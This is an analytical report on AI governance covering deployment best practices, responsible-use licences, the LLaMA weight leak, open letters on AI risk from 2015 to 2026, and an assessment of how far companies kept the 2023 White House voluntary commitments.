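In June 2022 three companies that sold access to language models, Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs, published a joint statement based on their experience. *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) recommends that providers publish rules against harmful use and enforce them with systems such as content filters, limits on the number of requests, and approval of customers' applications. It also recommends that providers test their models, document known weaknesses, disclose what they learn about safety, consult widely and treat the workers who review outputs with respect. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied approving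 quotations but did not promise in them to follow the practices.

Outsiders could check very little of this. They could see whether a company had published usage rules or a list of its model's weaknesses, but not how well its filters worked, how many abusers it had caught, or which lessons it had decided not to disclose. The statement set no deadlines, required no reports and specified no result that would stop a release. It was also presented as preliminary, with significant changes expected.

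The three companies hoped the principles would be useful to developers who published their weights, but the most concrete measures assume the developer runs the model. Those developers could still follow the advice on testing and documentation and publish usage rules, but they would need a way to enforce those rules.

### Licences that forbid harmful uses

One answer was to put the rules in the licence. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) argued that licences could make responsible use "legally enforceable", with each developer choosing which uses to forbid. Such licences became known as Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL. OpenRAIL licences let people use, modify and share a model freely, except for a list of forbidden uses. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions on the next user.

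The idea spread quickly. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) counted about 40,000 software and model repositories with such licences by the end of 2023. Two prominent examples from 2022 were BLOOM, a multilingual language model that more than 1,000 researchers developed in the BigScience project, and Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. Offenders later used versions of Stable Diffusion to make child sexual abuse imagery.

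Usually only the developer can enforce these terms, because the licence is an agreement between the developer and the user. Someone harmed by a user is not part of that agreement and would normally have to rely on other law. A research project like BigScience is also poorly placed to look for breaches. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) still called for ways to monitor whether people followed the restrictions, seven years after the idea first appeared.

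Public examples of a developer enforcing a use restriction are hard to find. There is much better evidence on whether the restrictions reach the people meant to obey them. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced licences from 1.6 million models into 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where an application used a model, the application's developers replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences written specifically for AI survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application.

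Someone who downloads an application under a permissive licence has little reason to suspect that the model inside it came with restrictions on its use. Those restrictions may still apply even if the application's licence omits them, though the omission does not prove that anyone used the model for a forbidden purpose.

Much of this is probably carelessness, because people also neglect undemanding licences. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 462 models and datasets that major organisations had labelled with permissive licences. Only seven included both the licence text and the copyright notice. If organisations often forget to attach a text file, a list of forbidden uses is unlikely to restrain someone who intends harm. *Don't Trust the Label* states that "a restrictive license is not enforcement" and advises developers who need compliance to use separate contracts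 or to control who can download the model.

### LLaMA and the limits of approved access

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, and offered the weights only to approved researchers for non-commercial use. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them. Meta asked some websites to remove copies, but it could not retrieve the ones people already had.

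The leak of Stable Diffusion had been a warning. Stability AI had planned to let people try the model on its own servers before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. In the same month as Meta's announcement, Solaiman called approval an unreliable way to control downloadable models because researchers share files with each other, but still considered it a useful barrier. That is fair if the aim is to slow casual users down.

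The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the weights. With four recipients, the number of partner organisations OpenAI had for GPT-2, the chance of a leak is about 0.4%. With 1,000 recipients it is about 63%. A developer can therefore share weights fairly safely with a few assessors, but sharing them with a whole research community is not much different from publishing them.

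In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 to anyone who accepted its licence, which allowed most businesses to use the model commercially but listed forbidden uses. McDuff and colleagues include Llama 2 among their notable examples of behavioural restrictions. Meta had largely stopped deciding who could have the weights and relied instead on rules about how people used them. The leak of the first LLaMA model may have made approving users individually look pointless, but Meta also had commercial reasons to want other companies building on its models, so it is hard to say how much the leak contributed.

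### More developers, weaker norms

Restraint lasted longest among people who knew each other and broadly agreed about the risk. Researchers talked Leahy out of publishing a model in 2019, but they had no way to stop the Brown students, who had considered the same risk and reached a different conclusion. In 2020 Leahy helped found EleutherAI, a research collective that later published its language models in full. EleutherAI and BigScience had never promised to withhold the weights they published, and they thought openness was the more responsible policy.

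Falling costs also brought in developers who had never been part of the discussion. Clark estimated that training a model like GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in 2019 and $250 in 2024. At that rate the cost halves roughly every eight months, so a norm that depends on restraint from everyone who can afford to build the model will not last long. Few organisations can pay to build a frontier model when it is new, so a norm among them has a better chance of delaying release. But Meta was one of them, and by July 2023 it had decided to publish.

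## Open letters on AI before the summer of 2026

In the case of GPT-2, persuasion worked mainly among researchers who knew each other. Open letters can reach far more people, including developers who have never met the signatories.

An open letter can have four kinds of effect. It can change what companies or governments do. It can get journalists, voters and legislators to pay more attention to a subject. It can show what experts believe, which is useful when outsiders assume that only a few eccentrics hold a view. And it can bind the signatories, if they promise something themselves.

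Eight prominent letters from 2015 to early 2026 did more to set agendas and express opinion than to change conduct. Only one bound its signatories.

| Letter | Changed conduct? | Set an agenda? | Showed what experts believed? | Bound signatories? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons letter, 2015 | No ban followed | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Autonomous weapons pledge, 2018 | Unclear | Possibly | Yes | Yes, but without checks |
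| Six-month pause, March 2023 | No pause followed | Probably | Only roughly | No |
| Extinction risk, May 2023 | No sign of it | Probably | Yes, clearly | No |
| Safety and openness, October 2023 | Unclear | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Right to warn, June 2024 | Unclear | Possibly | For a small group | No |
| Superintelligence, October 2025 | No ban followed | Possibly | For the named experts | No |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", early 2026 | Little, if at all | Possibly | For staff at two companies | No |

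### Autonomous weapons, 2015 and 2018

In July 2015, AI researchers announced an open letter against weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. It called for a ban on offensive weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, hosted the letter and verified signatures. The institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) eventually collected 34,378 signatures. An earlier count from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) is a better guide to expert opinion than the total alone, because it separated 2,981 AI and robotics researchers from 17,190 other supporters.

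The letter showed that many specialists, including Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, opposed such weapons. It did not lead to a ban. In September 2026, ministers and United Nations officials were still urging states to start negotiating a treaty, according to the Future of Life Institute.

In July 2018 the institute announced a pledge on the same subject. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed it, according to the institute's website (Conn, 2018). The signatories again called on governments to act, but they also promised that, until there were laws, they would take no part in developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, and would not support such work by others (wording published by Fortune, 2018).

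Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, so the promise was a corporate commitment. But nobody was responsible for checking compliance, and there was no penalty for a breach. The promise probably required little change from most signatories, since organisations such as University College London had no obvious plans to make weapons. Signatories of AI letters seldom promise anything about their own work, although scientists who design proteins with AI did so in 2024.

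### The call for a six-month pause

The best-known letter on AI is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer. If companies did not agree quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

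During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety rules under the supervision of outside auditors. The signatories also called for new regulators, liability for harm, oversight of large computing facilities and ways to trace leaked models.

The request was narrower than many people assumed. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not mean to stop AI research in general or the use of products already on the market. Developers could also still have published the weights of any model up to GPT-4's level. Above that level, a pause in training would have worked equally well for open and closed models, because neither kind would have been trained.

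Checking compliance would have been difficult. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, complained that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute sensibly suggested the amount of computation in a training run as a rough measure, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much GPT-4 took. The institute also did not explain how anyone would inspect a company's training runs.

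#### Who signed, and why

The institute had trouble verifying the names on its own list. More than 1,100 appeared at first, and some were false, including those of China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun. Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* noted that the rapper Ja Rule also seemed to have signed. The institute stopped displaying new signatures until its staff could vet them. It said that people had shared the letter on social media before the planned publication, and that some had maliciously added other people's names. By 31 March it had changed its process and could vouch for the names at the top of the list, but it gave no such assurance about the rest.

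The total number of signatures is also uncertain. The institute's copy of 5 May gives 27,565, while *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports more than 50,000 in under two months. The larger figure may include signatures the institute had not yet vetted.

Struckman and Kupiec, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Some signatories wanted to give companies an excuse to be cautious, while others hoped to make regulators act or the public pay attention.

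The sample is small, and people who answer such emails may not be typical. But the interviews show that signing the letter did not necessarily mean agreeing with its main request. The list of signatures is therefore good evidence that many experts were worried, but not of what they wanted done.

#### Signatories who went on building AI

Several signatories ran AI companies. Emad Mostaque headed Stability AI, and Connor Leahy, who had decided in 2019 not to publish his copy of GPT-2, headed Conjecture. Neither company seemed likely to build a model beyond GPT-4 in the next six months, so the pause would have changed little for them. Three DeepMind researchers were among the prominent signatories, but they could not commit the company to a pause.

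Elon Musk's signature drew the most attention. According to IndustryWeek, a state filing dates the founding of his company X.AI to 9 March 2023, almost two weeks before the date on the letter. In June, Musk said he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his view on record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk 'didn't think anyone would actually agree' to A.I. pause*). He officially launched the company in July, less than six months after signing (Fortune, 2023).

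The company released a chatbot, Grok, that November. The blog post *Grok This* observes that Musk had not strictly gone against the letter, because seven months had passed and Grok did not exceed GPT-4. That is correct, but it shows how little the letter required of him. OpenAI's lawyer later asked Musk in court why he had not disclosed his new company when he signed. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter", according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*. He was right, because the pause letter contained no promise, unlike the pledge on autonomous weapons he had also signed.

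#### What followed

No pause followed, and six months later Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) found that work on advanced AI was "still charging ahead". One signatory, the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, told Struckman and Kupiec that he thought companies had slowed down, but admitted it was impossible to know how fast they would otherwise have gone. Staff at leading laboratories raised the question of pace again in a July 2026 letter (Fortune, 2026).

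The case that the letter influenced the agenda is stronger. Axios credited the letter with making it more normal to express deep fears about AI. In the following months, voters told pollsters they were worried about AI, the White House gathered safety promises from companies, and the British government organised a summit on frontier AI. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, had more hope for the summit than for the companies' promises, which he called "not nearly up to the task".

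The institute said that UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science, had used the letter to press governments for faster action. It also said that the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked the American consumer protection regulator to stop new GPT releases. The second example is weaker evidence of the letter's influence than it looks, because the centre's president had signed the letter.

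The letter's influence is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were worrying people in the same months, and surveys do not settle the question. The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise awareness of such risks, asked Americans about a six-month pause before and after showing them media items on AI. Its surveys had only 50 participants each. This design can measure how a media item affects people who have just seen it, but not how much the letter changed national opinion.

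#### The critics

Some critics thought the institute was exaggerating what AI could do. Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote a paper the letter cites, called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, the philosopher Émile Torres blamed longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future. Torres argued that they had promoted human-level AI as humanity's saviour, persuaded billionaires to fund it and then become frightened by how fast it was progressing.

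Others objected to the letter's priorities. Mitchell told Reuters that ignoring present harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". In comments that the AI Now Institute republished, Sarah Myers West pointed to job losses, the dominance of a few companies and false claims about products. She feared that attention to hypothetical risks would distract from regulation that people needed immediately.

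The British Computer Society, a professional body, organised a letter in July 2023 that rejected predictions of catastrophe. Fortune (2023) reported the society's view that a pause was unrealistic and "played into the hands of bad actors". Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the organisers of the call for a pause had damaged their credibility with developers. Hoffman had a commercial interest in avoiding a pause, but he was right that the organisers needed developers' cooperation.

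The Future of Life Institute replied that present and future harms both deserved attention, and pointed to its support for laws against present harms. On hype, it argued that systems were becoming more powerful regardless of what people called them.

The charge of hype looks weaker now than it did in 2023, since models have far surpassed GPT-4. The charge of distraction is harder to judge. The signatories asked for liability and independent audits, which would have helped with present harms, but their main request was for a pause, which would have done nothing about products already in use.

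### One sentence on extinction

The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement of just 22 words on 30 May 2023. It called for the world to give the risk of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Meyer (2023) noted that many leading figures who had not signed the pause letter signed this statement. They included Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

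The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, did not want to offer "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions". The signatories disagreed about what the threat looked like and how to stop it, according to *Q&A* (2023), an interview in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The centre wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, Vice reported. In Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, Hendrycks called the statement a "coming out" for some industry leaders.

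By that standard the statement succeeded. Once the heads of three leading laboratories had signed it, fear of extinction became much harder to dismiss as a fringe view. Researchers still cite the signatories. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the race to build advanced AI, opens with the statement and the names of five people who signed it.

The statement is much weaker evidence that the companies would act on this belief, because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could all sign it without changing any plans. Its publicity was also limited, as CNN (2023) found that news organisations generally treated the warning as just another headline.

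Critics again complained that the statement neglected other harms, including some that its signatories had helped to create. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called it "openly regulatory interference", according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026). A *Nature* editorial excerpted by the AI Now Institute argued that talk of doomsday encouraged investment, fuelled competition between nations and weakened the case for regulation. Hendrycks replied that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were important risks too.

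The editorial's point about regulation fits the events of 2023 poorly, since Axios found regulators from Europe to China hurrying to finish their rules that year. Its point about competition is more persuasive, because a government that believes AI could be powerful enough to threaten humanity may well want to have it first.

### Openness, and the right to warn

Neither of the spring 2023 letters took a position on whether developers should publish weights, but Mozilla's joint statement on AI safety and openness did. It appeared at the end of October 2023, just before the British summit. Its signatories wanted openness, transparency and broad access to be a global priority, echoing the wording of the extinction statement. LeCun, whose name had appeared falsely on the pause letter, signed Mozilla's statement.

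The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models, but argued that the same was true of closed ones and that public access and scrutiny made technology safer. This is a good argument about flaws that outsiders can find and a developer can fix, but it is less convincing about a dangerous ability in weights that people have already downloaded.

The statement showed that experts were divided over open weights. This mattered because policymakers could easily have taken the sentence on extinction as a sign of wider agreement. The statement's influence on policy is hard to trace, and it did not commit any developer to publish weights or to test them first. Mozilla kept working on the subject, and *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) came out of a later meeting that included people from Mozilla, EleutherAI, Meta and the US AI Safety Institute.

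In June 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter asking AI companies for a "right to warn". They said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risks, as Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism, to let staff report concerns anonymously to boards and regulators, and not to retaliate against people who went public after those channels failed.

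Platformer criticised the group for giving few details of what had gone wrong. The criticism is fair, but the lack of detail partly resulted from the confidentiality the signatories were protesting against. The letter's effect on conduct is uncertain, because OpenAI had already begun releasing former employees from their non-disparagement promises the month before, after press reports about those promises.

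Protection for staff matters especially for open-weight models, because employees may be the only people who know before release whether the company ran the tests it promised.

### A prohibition on superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute made a new demand of governments that went well beyond a six-month pause. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in".

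The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, five Nobel laureates, a former chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) describes the coalition as unprecedented. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatories.

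People could sign on the statement's own website or through the campaign platform Eko. The commentator plex (2025), in *Statement on Superintelligence*, thought that signatures through Eko were checked less strictly but still added to the total. If so, the total shows that the cause was popular but shows little about expert opinion, for which the prominent names are better evidence.

The text did not specify who would decide when scientists had reached a consensus, and its signatories interpreted it differently. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. The actor Stephen Fry saw no need to pursue superintelligence at all.

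The institute published an opinion poll alongside the statement. It found that 64% of Americans did not want anyone to develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the existing state of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed from the second figure that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence. That overstates the result, because someone can be undecided, or dislike the lack of regulation, without opposing a race. Since the poll came out on the same day as the statement, it cannot show that the statement changed anyone's mind.

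Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) noted that Silicon Valley had not heeded the institute's 2023 call for a pause. Silicon Valley did not heed the new statement either. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the sentence on extinction, which publicly acknowledged the danger, but they did not sign the new statement, which asked governments to forbid the work.

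### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" unless it removed some restrictions on classified use of its models. Anthropic refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or autonomous killing without human oversight. Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter asking their leaders to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing the same demands, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported.

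The organisers of the open letter signed by Google and OpenAI employees did not work for any AI company. They verified that each signatory was a current employee of one of the two companies, but let people withhold their names from the public, which about half did. This method was better than an open sign-up form because readers knew which group the signatures came from and staff could sign with less fear for their jobs. The Decoder reported about 225 signatures early on, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* later put the number at almost a thousand.

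The signatories believed that the government was using each company's fear that its rivals would give in. Reece (2026), in *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic*, quotes their argument that this could work only while the companies did not know each other's positions. The reasoning is sound, because a company has more reason to refuse a customer if it expects its rivals to refuse too.

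Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company would draw the same lines as Anthropic, though he may have decided this without the letter. The Pentagon still labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon, and Amodei called its approach "safety theater", according to Fortune (2026). The letter had not united the companies, but it had shown solidarity among the staff, and employees of Google and OpenAI then supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

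By April, Google was reportedly close to a deal of its own that would let the military use its Gemini model for classified work. More than 560 Google employees asked the company to refuse all such work, according to ICTbusiness' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*. They warned that the military could use the company's AI for autonomous weapons without employees finding out.

Secrecy of that kind would make it hard for Google DeepMind to know whether it was keeping its 2018 pledge. Developers of open-weight models always face this problem. They also cannot do what the Google and OpenAI staff asked for, because an army can run a downloaded model on its own computers and the developer has no service to withhold.

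## The White House commitments of 2023 and how far they were kept

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

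The White House presented the promises as "only a first step" towards binding rules. They were the first major commitments that leading AI companies had made to governments, and researchers have since scored all 16 signatories on them. The companies promised to:

1. test models by having staff and outside experts try to make them misbehave, a practice called red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
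3. protect unreleased weights against theft and leaks;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. develop ways to show that audio and images came from AI;
6. publish reports on what new models can do, where they fall short and how they did in safety tests;
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
8. support AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer, and teach people about the technology.

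### Wording that outsiders could test

Some of the commitments are specific enough to check. The companies promised that their red-teaming would give "significant attention" to several named dangers, including a model's ability to copy itself. A year later, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for this. Meta replied that it tested whether its models could carry out cyberattacks on their own, which could be considered a precursor. Critics could raise this objection only because the promise named the danger, and Meta's reply answers it only partially at best.

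Companies that signed in September had more discretion than the earlier signatories. Under the revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), they agreed to consider each danger only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and presumably each company decides what is relevant.

Other promises are precise, but the public cannot see whether companies keep them. Each company promised to limit access to unreleased weights to "those whose job function requires it". An auditor with access to the company's systems could check this, but the commitments did not designate one, and Fortune (2023) noted that they did not specify who would hold the companies accountable.

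The promise to reward reports of flaws was loose enough for companies to meet it with little effort. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that even a scheme excluding many problems with models "arguably complies". The schemes at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

The most serious omission was any explanation of how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release a model, a gap that Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. Companies did not promise to set thresholds for such decisions until the Seoul summit in 2024.

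### The gap around public weights

The third commitment was the only one to deal directly with weights, and it covered only unreleased ones, so companies remained free to publish. The White House's September summary, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), goes slightly further. It records the companies' agreement that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". A company could meet both conditions by discussing the risks and then choosing to publish.

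Ee and O'Brien found no detail on how companies should make that decision. They were not surprised, because Meta had published some of its most advanced models while most other signatories were reluctant to publish theirs. An agreement they could all sign was unlikely to settle the question.

Within a month, Senator Mark Warner raised this gap in letters to the seven chief executives. Warner (2023) welcomed the commitments but wrote that highly capable open models would benefit from similar ones before release. He urged the companies to extend the commitments to their less capable models, because their wide use could make them the most frequently misused. He also asked for licence terms and monitoring to prevent the worst abuses, although monitoring would work only for closed models.

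The September text partly did what Warner wanted by comparing each new model only with its developer's own best. This brought in companies such as Stability AI, whose best models were open but did not lead the industry. It did not cover the weaker models that a company openly releases while keeping its strongest ones closed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, would have fallen outside both texts in 2025 because OpenAI already had stronger closed models.

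### Turning promises into scores

Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 items, each based on a passage from the White House text, and judged all 16 companies on every item, making 480 decisions in total. A company received a point for an item only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the item described. The researchers used documents they had gathered by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For items about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI or Llama 3.3 for Meta.

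Two researchers scored each item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest. Random guessing would produce agreement about half the time, so the scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. A single point changes a company's score by 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps between companies should not be given much weight.

The average score was 53.3%, although the paper's abstract gives 52%. The paper also gives two different scores for both Palantir and Scale AI.

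| Signed | Companies and scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Cohere 43%, Palantir 37% or 47%, Scale AI 37% or 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because membership could earn a company two points for sharing information, but those points account for less than seven percentage points of it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories, who include all six members, already worked in ways that suited the commitments.

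The scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Items | Average score | Companies with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Sharing information | 4 | 53% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Securing weights | 3 | 23% | Palantir, by default |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 2 | 34% | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Marking AI content | 4 | 92% | 14 companies |
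| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Anthropic |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Google |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | None |

Companies did well where a promise also helped them sell their products. All 16 companies described what their models could do. Only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard, which required tests for severe dangers such as help with weapons or harm to children. Five published their red-teaming results, and none earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

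The reporting scores are probably the most useful for open-weight models. Meta's documentation for Llama 3.3 covered tests for cyberattacks, child safety and weapons, but described the red-teaming without giving the results. Microsoft's report on Phi-4, another open-weight model, gave red-teaming results but no tests for weapons. The scoring criteria did not cover whether a report came out before the weights did, and the White House text set no deadline for reports. A good score therefore does not show that outsiders had any warning before the weights were released, after which a model cannot be recalled.

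### How a company scored on weight security

A company can receive three points under the commitment on securing weights: one for protecting its weights with specific security measures, one for having a programme to detect insiders who might steal or leak its models, and one for allowing access only to staff who need it. General good practice in computer security does not count.

Microsoft received two points out of three, or 67%, because it had described security controls for its models and strict limits on access to its AI technology, but not an insider-threat programme covering its models. Anthropic also scored 67%. It had published measures to protect its weights and mentioned an insider-threat programme, but had not said specifically that it restricted access to the weights. Google received one point for its access controls. Meta received none because it had said it intended to detect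 insider threats but had not shown that it had done so.

The average for this commitment depends on how Palantir, which does not develop frontier models, is scored. In the detailed scores, Palantir gets full marks by default, which makes the average 23%. The abstract reports 17%, the average if Palantir gets zero. Leaving Palantir out would give 18%. The finding that most companies disclosed very little about weight security holds in all three cases.

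Meta's score of zero is harder to interpret. Anyone could download Llama 3.3 by the time of the study, so its weights no longer needed protection from theft. They did need it before the release, when a leak could have put the model into circulation before testing was complete, but the score does not show how well Meta guarded them then. Microsoft's 67% has a similar weakness, because the evidence was a document from 2023 and Phi-4 dates from late 2024.

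### Disclosure and conduct

A low score means that a company published too little evidence, not that it broke a promise. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that published nothing about the other seven may or may not have kept them. Describing defences in detail may also help thieves, so it is sensible for companies to withhold some information about weight security. The researchers reply that at least one company satisfied each of the three security items, so the others could disclose more. That seems fair, since stating that an insider programme exists reveals little.

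The 64% average for public reporting is the study's closest measure of actual compliance, but it may include models that the commitment didn't cover. When Microsoft signed in July 2023, the commitment applied only to models more powerful than any on the market. Phi-4 was a small model that probably never met that condition, in which case Microsoft had not promised a report on it.

Some commitments did not apply to every company. Eight of the 16 signatories had flagship models that produced no audio or images, and these companies by default received all four points for marking AI content. In the detailed scores, seven of Palantir's 14 points came from defaults of this kind. Removing the items that did not apply would lower the average for all companies from 53% to about 50%.

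The scoring was sometimes stricter than the promise. Under the White House text, companies could either create a reward scheme for reporting flaws or add AI to an existing one. The researchers gave a point for each, so five companies that had done only one scored 50%. If either had been enough, the average for that commitment would have been 50% instead of 34%.

The overall score also depends on how many phrases the White House wrote about each subject. Public reporting accounts for seven points, and rewarding people who report flaws accounts for two. A company earns as many points for training workers to use AI as for a programme to stop insiders stealing its weights. For readers mainly interested in catastrophic misuse, the individual items are more useful than the total.

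High scores can mislead too. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming, based on its documents about o1 and its network of outside testers. But Transformer cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed internal testing of another model, GPT-4o, into a single week. A whistleblower said staff had planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Both accounts may be accurate, because a company can test one model carefully and hurry the next. A study that ignores press reports could not have considered the account of GPT-4o's testing.

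The two assessments conflict more directly over OpenAI's reward scheme. Wang and colleagues credit OpenAI with extending it to problems with its models, citing a 2023 document, but Transformer reported in 2024 that the scheme excluded such problems. Wang and colleagues also make at least one mistake in their evidence for Google. They cite the model card for Gemma, Google's open-weight family, to show that Google had listed appropriate uses for its closed model, Gemini.

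Companies sometimes judged themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta said it had met the promise to share information by publishing material about its models' abilities and limits. The researchers counted only information that was not already public, though Meta still earned three of the four points, largely through the Frontier Model Forum. Meta's position is understandable for a developer that publishes its weights, but companies should first tell each other privately about some findings, such as a newly found way around a model's safeguards.

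These scores don't show what the commitments changed. The study has no figures for companies that never signed, or for the signatories before they signed, so it cannot make the comparisons that King and Lenox made for Responsible Care. In July 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and six replied. Its article, summarised in the Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?*, found more red-teaming and more watermarks, but it was unclear how much of this was due to the commitments.

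### After the change of administration

When President Donald Trump took office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had put legal requirements on developers. The commitments did not depend on the order, because they were the companies' own promises. The companies had intended them to last until similar regulations came into force, but nobody had specified who would decide when that had happened.

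However, the promises had lost an important source of pressure. Biden's officials had described them as a bridge to government action and said they would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities. With the order gone, the companies had less reason to expect federal rules if they did too little.

A few weeks later Anthropic removed the 2023 commitments from its website but left up its promises about sexual abuse imagery. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, noticed the change, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

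Anthropic's deletion of the promise from its website was a step backwards. Wang and colleagues cite the company's practice of listing each commitment beside the actions it had taken as an example for other companies, and outsiders had few other ways to follow what a signatory was doing. The deletion does not prove that Anthropic stopped keeping the promise, and there is no evidence that it changed its practices at that point.

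In July 2026, Anthropic was still publishing an account of how it met its voluntary commitments. The account referred to the G7 code of conduct and the Seoul commitments. Anthropic also had a separate document, from December 2025, on how it complied with a Californian law and other regulations. As more such laws come into force, companies could argue that parts of the 2023 promises have expired.

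Neither Wang and colleagues nor Transformer reports that any signatory was penalized for falling short. Those that did fall short were criticized, which probably did them little harm. Apple scored lowest, but it had a reasonable excuse, because it had signed only about five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

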